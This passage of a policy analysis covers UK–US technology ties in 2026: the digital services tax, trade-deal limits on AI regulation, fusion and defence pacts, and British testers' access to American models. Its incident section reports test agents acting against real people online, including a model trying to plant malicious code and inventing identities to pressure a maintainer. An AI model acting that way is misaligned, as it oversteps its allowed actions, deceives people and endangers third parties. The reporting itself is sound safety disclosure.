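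The Americans soon put pressure on the new government. In mid-August Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, insisted that the tariff threats were "not a bluff". In *Will Britain back down on the digital services tax?* (2026), The Spectator Australia asked whether the new chancellor, John Healey, would give in. On 19 August, Ventura's *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (2026) reported that Burnham's government was now willing to "discuss" the tax with the United States, which looked like a concession.

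The offer was smaller than it sounded. According to Politico, whose report Kirkwood cites, the government intended to replace the tax with "a global solution" once one was in place, rather than simply scrap it. Britain had said much the same when it introduced the tax in 2020. The United States would get what it wanted only after an international agreement, and Trump was an obstacle to one. In *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (Lacey, 2026), the campaign group Tax Justice UK accused him of trying to weaken an international deal against corporate tax avoidance.

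Even so, the government's language had changed since December 2025, when ministers insisted that they would not negotiate the tax away. Eight months later they were prepared to talk about it. Starmer had also declined in 2025 to guarantee that a digital trade deal would leave the tax alone, referring instead to "ongoing discussions", according to TaxWatch, a British group that scrutinises corporate tax. His government had come close to cutting the tax in return for lower tariffs. Burnham's offer was therefore at least as much a return to an earlier British position as a new one.

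Campaigners responded on 21 September with an open letter to Burnham and Healey, published in Tax Justice UK's *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026). They asked the government to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies. That would bring a dispute about taxing search engines and online shopping into the industry the Tech Prosperity Deal was supposed to promote. Burnham met Trump for the first time the next day, at the United Nations in New York.

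The meeting produced no public settlement. In late October, Kirkwood still described the deal as partially revived and its future as uncertain. Neither government appears to have announced an agreement on the tax, online safety or the deal itself in November or early December.

### The case against trading away digital rules

By the autumn, critics were as worried about a possible digital trade agreement as about the tax. The governments were negotiating one, according to *New analysis shows the UK-US Digital Trade Agreement puts Big Tech regulation*, an article by AFTINET, an Australian network that campaigns on trade. The article summarises *The Price of the Deal*, published in October 2026 by the Trade Justice Movement, a British coalition.

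The coalition's argument about AI concerns the rules on source code and algorithms in recent American trade agreements. Companies understandably want to stop governments from demanding their code and passing it to competitors, but a regulator may need to know how an AI system works to judge whether it is safe. The coalition argues that accepting a similar rule would make it much harder for Britain to require AI companies to undergo safety tests or independent audits, or to explain how their systems operate.

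A binding trade agreement could limit the AI law that Labour had promised. The Tech Prosperity Deal left ministers free to introduce one whenever they chose, but a trade agreement could restrict them and their successors. American companies could then press Washington to complain if Britain made testing compulsory.

The coalition has similar concerns about online safety. Ofcom needs information about platforms and their algorithms to check whether the platforms comply with the law, and broad protection for commercial secrets could make that information harder to get. Rules against discrimination could also threaten the Digital Services Tax without mentioning it, because the United States could argue that a tax paid mostly by American companies discriminates against them. The report also covers competition, data protection and the proposed restrictions on social media for under-16s.

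All of this depends on a text that the governments have not published. They could write exceptions for regulators, and a good one would remove much of the danger. An exception that let officials demand information during a particular investigation might help Ofcom pursue a company it suspected of breaking the law, but it might not cover routine tests of every new frontier model before release.

The technology industry and the critics agree that a trade agreement could limit British regulation in ways the Tech Prosperity Deal cannot, but they disagree about whether that would be desirable. *Written Evidence UK trade with the US* (2026), from the lobby group CCIA, describes the deal as an attempt to encourage collaboration. It notes that the deal does not set binding rules to align regulations or remove trade barriers, and recommends building a digital trade agreement on top of it.

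Chatham House made a more political case in April 2025, warning that cutting a tax on technology giants would be unpopular for a government that had reduced welfare spending and raised taxes on British businesses, and that it could undermine wider efforts to regulate the technology giants. The second point is stronger for the AI dispute because, if tariff threats succeeded against the tax, Washington would have good reason to try them against an AI law.

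The government does not appear to have replied directly to *The Price of the Deal*. Its general answer was its December 2025 statement that it would not negotiate away digital regulation or tax. Burnham has also presented Britain as a leader on AI safety, which would be hard to reconcile with a treaty that prevented compulsory testing. But ministers have already softened their position on the tax, so critics have some reason to want a firmer promise on AI. The talks had stalled on online safety, which suggests Britain had not given Washington what it wanted there.

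### Fusion and defence agreements outside the deal

While these arguments continued, the two governments announced three narrower agreements in September 2026, two on fusion energy and one on defence.

| | Fusion computing | Fusion regulation | AI and autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 14 September 2026 | 14 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 |
| Partners | UK Atomic Energy Authority and Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory | The two governments | UK Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and US Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office |
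| Plan | Combine expertise in AI, computing and fusion | Cooperate more closely on regulation | Develop compatible military systems faster |
| Joint funding | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Similar plan in the Tech Prosperity Deal | Yes | Yes | No |

Fusion produces energy by joining light atoms, as the Sun does. Researchers use supercomputers to simulate the extremely hot gas inside a fusion machine, and AI can speed up some of that work. Under the first agreement, the British authority and the Princeton laboratory would form a supercomputing partnership to help bring commercial fusion closer. The second was a joint statement on regulation, intended to attract investment, since companies are more likely to pay for a power plant if they know which rules it must meet.

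The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero announced the agreements on the morning of the London summit where officials were due to sign them. The announcement also cited large sums from other programmes. The £2.5 billion for fusion is British public money that the government had announced in June 2025, before the Tech Prosperity Deal existed. The £125 million for an AI Growth Zone at Culham in Oxfordshire, which includes £45 million for a supercomputer, is also British money. The department linked the agreements to more than 10,000 British fusion jobs by 2030, but did not say how many depended on working with the Americans.

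Both fusion agreements closely match plans in the Tech Prosperity Deal to use AI in fusion research and develop compatible regulation. They also fit the report that the February talks had started with nuclear power and fusion. But the department referred to a "golden age" nuclear deal and does not appear to have mentioned the Tech Prosperity Deal. Officials may have seen the agreements as part of that deal's revival, or simply as the next step in a much older scientific relationship.

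The defence partnership went further beyond the 2025 text. Britain's Ministry of Defence and the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, would work together on AI and autonomy, meaning machines that can operate with little human control. The Prime Minister's Office promised in *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) that the partnership would help protect sea lanes, airspace and other critical infrastructure, and speed up the delivery of "trusted, interoperable capabilities". The word "interoperable", applied here to military technology, had described the two safety institutes' testing work in the 2024 memorandum.

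Burnham announced only the "launch of work" on the partnership. Downing Street named the two defence bodies that would run it but gave no budget, timetable or list of systems they would build. Its description of the partnership did not include UK AISI or the American testing centre, although "trusted" systems would presumably need testing.

The same press release reported a more concrete result. The week before, the 12-metre British undersea drone Excalibur had fired a heavyweight torpedo in British waters, the first time either country had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed underwater vessel. The firing was part of AUKUS, the existing defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, not the new partnership. Downing Street presented the AI and autonomy work as building on AUKUS, and does not appear to have linked that work to the Tech Prosperity Deal.

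Britain obtained all three agreements while the Digital Services Tax was still in place. The pause therefore put less pressure on Britain than it had seemed to in December 2025, because Washington was willing to cooperate separately on the subjects it cared about. The tariff threat remained, and Britain could not avoid it by signing separate agreements.

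## Who sees American models first: the testing partnership in 2026

On 24 September 2026, two days after Burnham announced the defence partnership on AI, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had tested them. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the decision. UK AISI had always needed a company's consent to test an unreleased model. In 2026 it also needed the US government's consent, which neither the 2024 memorandum nor the Tech Prosperity Deal had promised.

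### British tests in the first half of the year

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began 2026 with good access to American models. Late in 2025 it had evaluated a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In the spring it published tests, listed on its blog, of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview did much better than earlier models in multi-step simulated attacks, and GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish.

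The Mythos Preview test is good evidence of British access, because Anthropic offered that model only to selected organisations through a cyber defence programme called Project Glasswing. Ministers refused to say which models the institute had tested before release, so it may have tested more than the published tests show.

The two institutes published much less together, though they may have done other joint work in private. Between January and October 2026, the only joint evaluation of a named model on UK AISI's blog was a preliminary assessment in July of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. In 2024 the institutes had jointly tested new American models before release, whereas this assessment covered a Chinese competitor. Evaluating such competitors is one of the tasks the Trump administration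 gave CAISI in 2025.

### Washington takes over the guest list

On 9 June Anthropic launched one underlying model in two forms (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards in Mythos 5 and offered it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers "in collaboration with the US government".

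When a Fable 5 user asked about certain risky topics, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. A British tester with an ordinary account who asked a hacking question might therefore measure the wrong model. In 2024 testers using public accounts had to work around refusals, but by 2026 they needed special access to reach the strongest abilities.

In July the American government reportedly began deciding who got that access. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that, under a programme called Gold Eagle, Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the organisations on their restricted lists. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources. The White House called participation voluntary, which may be true in law, but a company that wants good relations with the government would find such a request hard to refuse.

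Bloomberg also reported that the government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. UK AISI was running Mythos 5 in late July, so either the block had ended by then or it did not cover the institute.

### The incident in UK AISI's own tests

On 28 July UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They traced it to a hacking test, which AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes. Staff had tested seven models on two simulated networks across 122 runs. To measure the models' full abilities, they had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

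In 10 of the runs, an AI agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. The staff counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

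UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. It also accepted some of the blame, because in several runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The agents had also not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet", according to the institute's technical report, as quoted by the legal news service Out-Law. These faults don't fully explain the agent's behaviour, which also occurred in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

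The staff stopped all related tests within an hour of the alert and disabled internal access to the most capable models. UK AISI published its account on 4 August and described new security measures on 1 October, acknowledging that work remained. By late October it no longer gave models open internet access by default in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

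No published account appears to attribute the American restrictions to this incident, but a link is conceivable. The official reason for the September request was the security of American systems, and UK AISI had just disclosed that models in its care had targeted people on GitHub, an American platform. The reported reversal also came ten days after the institute described its new security measures.

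The evidence against a link is stronger. CNBC reported the government's control over access lists before the incident. The American official who later defended the request mentioned the companies' nationality but not British security. Anthropic, whose model had behaved worst, kept working with UK AISI, and the two published their follow-up investigations on the same day in October.

The incident also showed what Anthropic gained from British testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models, published on 1 September, raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". It cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, presumably including the British one.

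### Mythos 5.1 goes to American organisations

The models in that document were Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to the public, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and wrote in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The company added that it was working with the US government to add more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible.

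Anthropic reportedly did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

Some outside testing continued. Researchers at METR, an American non-profit, examined whether the model could speed up AI research and agreed with Anthropic that this risk was low. But UK AISI had been studying a different question in its cyber tests, and Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as one of its two strongest models yet for hacking. British staff could open an account for Fable 5.1, with the drawbacks of any public version.

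### The request and the official reason

Politico's report of 24 September suggested an explanation. The request had come from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, and covered OpenAI as well as Anthropic. The White House wanted to make sure American models were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that Washington had asked "because they're American companies" and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

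The security argument has some force. A model that is very good at finding software flaws will find some that nobody has repaired. A government would like to repair its own systems before more people have the model, since each additional holder is another place it could be stolen from. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so the delay that protects American systems also means that British defenders start their repairs later. Washington was also content for a group of American organisations to have Mythos 5.1 before UK AISI did, even though the institute belongs to one of its closest intelligence allies.

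Two days before Politico's report, the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request to these releases and said this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. This is less certain than the case of Mythos 5.1, because neither company had replied to his request for confirmation when he published. By then, it was also too late to test the models before release.

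A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Henry de Zoete, one of UK AISI's two directors, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. However, the institute was still able to evaluate another new American model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and published the results on 28 September. In simulations, Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

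### Was it the policy for every new model?

The official's claim could mean that Washington had always kept frontier models from Britain until it had finished its own review. It could also mean only that American testers normally went first, and that British testers could still see a model before the public did.

The earlier record contradicts the stronger claim:

| Model | British access | Order of testing |
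|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Before release | Britain tested it, then sent its results to the US institute |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, late 2024 | Before release | Both institutes tested in the period before release |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | Work on safeguards began before release | No American review first in OpenAI's account |
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Before release | Not public |
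| Mythos 5, June 2026 | In use at UK AISI by 25 July | Not public |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | None before release | US organisations only |

The first two rows date from Joe Biden's presidency, so an official could fairly say that "our policy" meant Trump's. The third row is harder for him to explain because the British work with OpenAI began in May 2025, when Trump was already president, and OpenAI does not mention any need to wait for Washington in its account of the work.

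The weaker claim could be true of 2026. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government on 9 June, more than six weeks before the British tests that went wrong, which left plenty of time for an American review. Even if the claim is true, the policy would have been only months old, and Kelly's reporting suggests that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model it kept from Britain before release. The official was probably describing a recent practice as a long-standing one.

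### The reversal, and what Britain has received since

*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give UK AISI early access to their models without running afoul of the administration. Neither Trump's representatives nor the companies immediately commented. The change allowed the companies to share models but did not require them to.

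The US government does not appear to have explained the reversal. It may have finished securing the systems it was worried about, or decided that the quarrel with Britain was not worth continuing. The administration was also becoming less hostile to oversight in general. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

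*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) states that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between two newspaper reports. If Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the same policy, as Politico's account suggests, the interruption lasted at least 40 days, from the system card of 1 September to 11 October.

Much of the story rests on people who did not give their names:

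| Claim | Who supports it publicly |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 went only to US organisations at launch | Anthropic, in its announcement |
| UK AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI's director |
| The White House asked both companies to hold models back | Two unnamed people in Politico and an unnamed British official in Bloomberg |
| The request came from the National Cyber Director's office | Politico's unnamed sources |
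| OpenAI complied | Apparently nobody |
| Washington withdrew the request | The Telegraph, with no immediate comment from Trump's representatives |
| UK AISI has received new models since | Apparently nobody |

Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes Politico's two sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The request is still fairly well established, because an American official defended it, a British official confirmed the report, and the two governments had little reason to invent the same embarrassing story.

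There is much less evidence about what happened next. On 9 November Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 and invited organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). By mid-November UK AISI had not listed an evaluation of the model on its blog. This is weak evidence that no evaluation took place, because the institute keeps many results private and may publish others weeks after a release. But outsiders cannot yet confirm that the reversal gave British testers access to a new model.

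### From CAISI to CAISSI

If American officials insist on reviewing models first, British testers may have to wait for an American institute far weaker than their own. The US body became CAISSI in the autumn, when the government added "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, to its name. The Associated Press described the institute's condition on 8 November in a story that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

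CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for the British institute. The American budget has barely changed since 2024, while the models have become much harder to test. UK AISI's technical team grew from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than a hundred technical experts in October 2026.

The American institute also lacked a leader. In April the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the institute's parent agency, took over as acting director. By August members of Congress were asking why the institute had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. OpenAI, whose products the institute tests, had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

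Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Citing the news site The Information, Reuters wrote in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the institute.

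Kratsios announced the pause of the Tech Prosperity Deal in December 2025, and Cairncross runs the office that reportedly asked the companies to withhold their models. UK AISI's main American partner would therefore answer to the two officials most closely associated with Washington's recent restrictions on cooperation. They could restore joint testing quickly or block it without having to persuade another department.

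Critics in the United States fear that political appointees could alter or bury findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others argue that being near the president could bring the institute more influence and money. A White House official told The Information that the move was made because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That is believable, since the institute had lost two directors in a year.

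The end of publication may be the more immediate loss for Britain. In 2024 the institutes compared their methods publicly. If the American institute now shares its results only within the US government, UK AISI can learn from them only when Washington chooses to pass them on.

### A legal right to test

The day after the reported reversal, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), that "We will legislate wherever necessary", but he did not announce a law that would give UK AISI access to models. The British government was also preparing to push for tougher AI security and international regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Butcher called the reversal a big win for Britain but expected a fight to follow.

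A law would end Britain's reliance on goodwill, but it could have helped only partly in September. If Parliament had required every company to give UK AISI a frontier model before selling it in Britain, the rule would have covered Fable 5.1, which Anthropic offered to everyone, but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations.

Parliament could write a broader law covering any model made by a company that does business in Britain. Companies could then cite it when declining an informal White House request. But if Washington issued a binding order, a company would have to break either British or American law, and an American company with most of its staff and computers in the United States would probably obey the American one. Ministers would also risk another trade dispute while the argument over the Digital Services Tax was still unresolved.

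In late November Burnham was still asking for cooperation. UK AISI's directors had briefed him on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they warned that AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". They also saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems.

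Burnham responded by calling for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One of its four principles is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also says that he is "offering" companies UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. Companies can decline this help. The government promised to pass a cyber security bill covering essential services and data centres, but Downing Street's description of it includes no right to test models.

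The government has been more definite about funding. The Budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. UK AISI will get only part of this. A bigger budget would make the institute more useful to companies, but it could not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 in September.

### Canada and other partners

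On 13 October, two days after the reported reversal, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes that began in May 2024. They planned to regularly exchange information on what frontier models can do, to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and to develop security standards that each country could recognise. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they would also share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

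These plans closely resemble the UK–US memorandum of 2024, including the promise only to "explore" staff exchanges. They fill some of the gaps left by the Tech Prosperity Deal, but not the main one, because Canada has no authority over OpenAI or Anthropic. If the US government asks those companies to keep a model from foreign testers, Canadian testers will presumably have to wait too. The Five Eyes channel does not bypass the United States either, which is a member.

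Britain had also agreed to work with the Australian institute in May and issued a joint statement on AI safety with Germany in June. These partners could divide up the testing of models they already have, and might be harder to ignore if they all asked for access at once. Agreements with companies may do more to secure access. UK AISI signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026 that includes testing for dangerous abilities. Politico's report named only OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google and Microsoft are also American, and Washington could make the same request of them.

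### Work that needs no early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggested that UK AISI should depend less on seeing models first and help build a British industry of companies that check AI systems for customers. The institute's free testing software, Inspect, could become the standard tool, and the institute could help set requirements for firms that evaluate AI used in critical infrastructure. An official accreditation body could then certify those firms. The government has estimated that, with the right support, the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, up from just over £1 billion.

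They also proposed research into verifying what AI developers are doing and tracing the actions of AI agents. They thought Britain could act as an honest broker on these subjects because it is not an AI superpower. All this would take UK AISI beyond its current remit, and they warned against stretching its technical staff too thin.

British staff can also keep testing by using open-weight models, which they can download without permission. In July UK AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap holds, British testers who don't get access to a new American model can examine an open one that is about as capable within roughly half a year.

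Half a year's delay may be tolerable for planning cyber defences, but it defeats the purpose of pre-deployment testing. A different model with similar scores may also fail differently. In the July incident, Mythos 5 acted outside its task in about one run in five and GPT-5.6 Sol in about one in 35, although both were strong models facing the same kind of challenge.

### The encryption briefing

In December Britain received important information about American AI without testing a model. Anthropic and OpenAI had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). The United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned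 algorithms in current use. The agency saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

The American government came first and its partners afterwards, as Washington had wanted in September. This time the order suited Britain reasonably well. The secret was a specific finding, and British officials mostly needed enough detail to judge it and protect their own systems. The two countries' security agencies have decades of practice at sharing such information, and could do so without UK AISI having the models.

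Briefings are limited to what somebody already knows and is willing to share. Nobody could have briefed Britain in advance on Mythos 5's July attempt to plant malicious code, because nobody knew about it until UK AISI staff investigated their own test.
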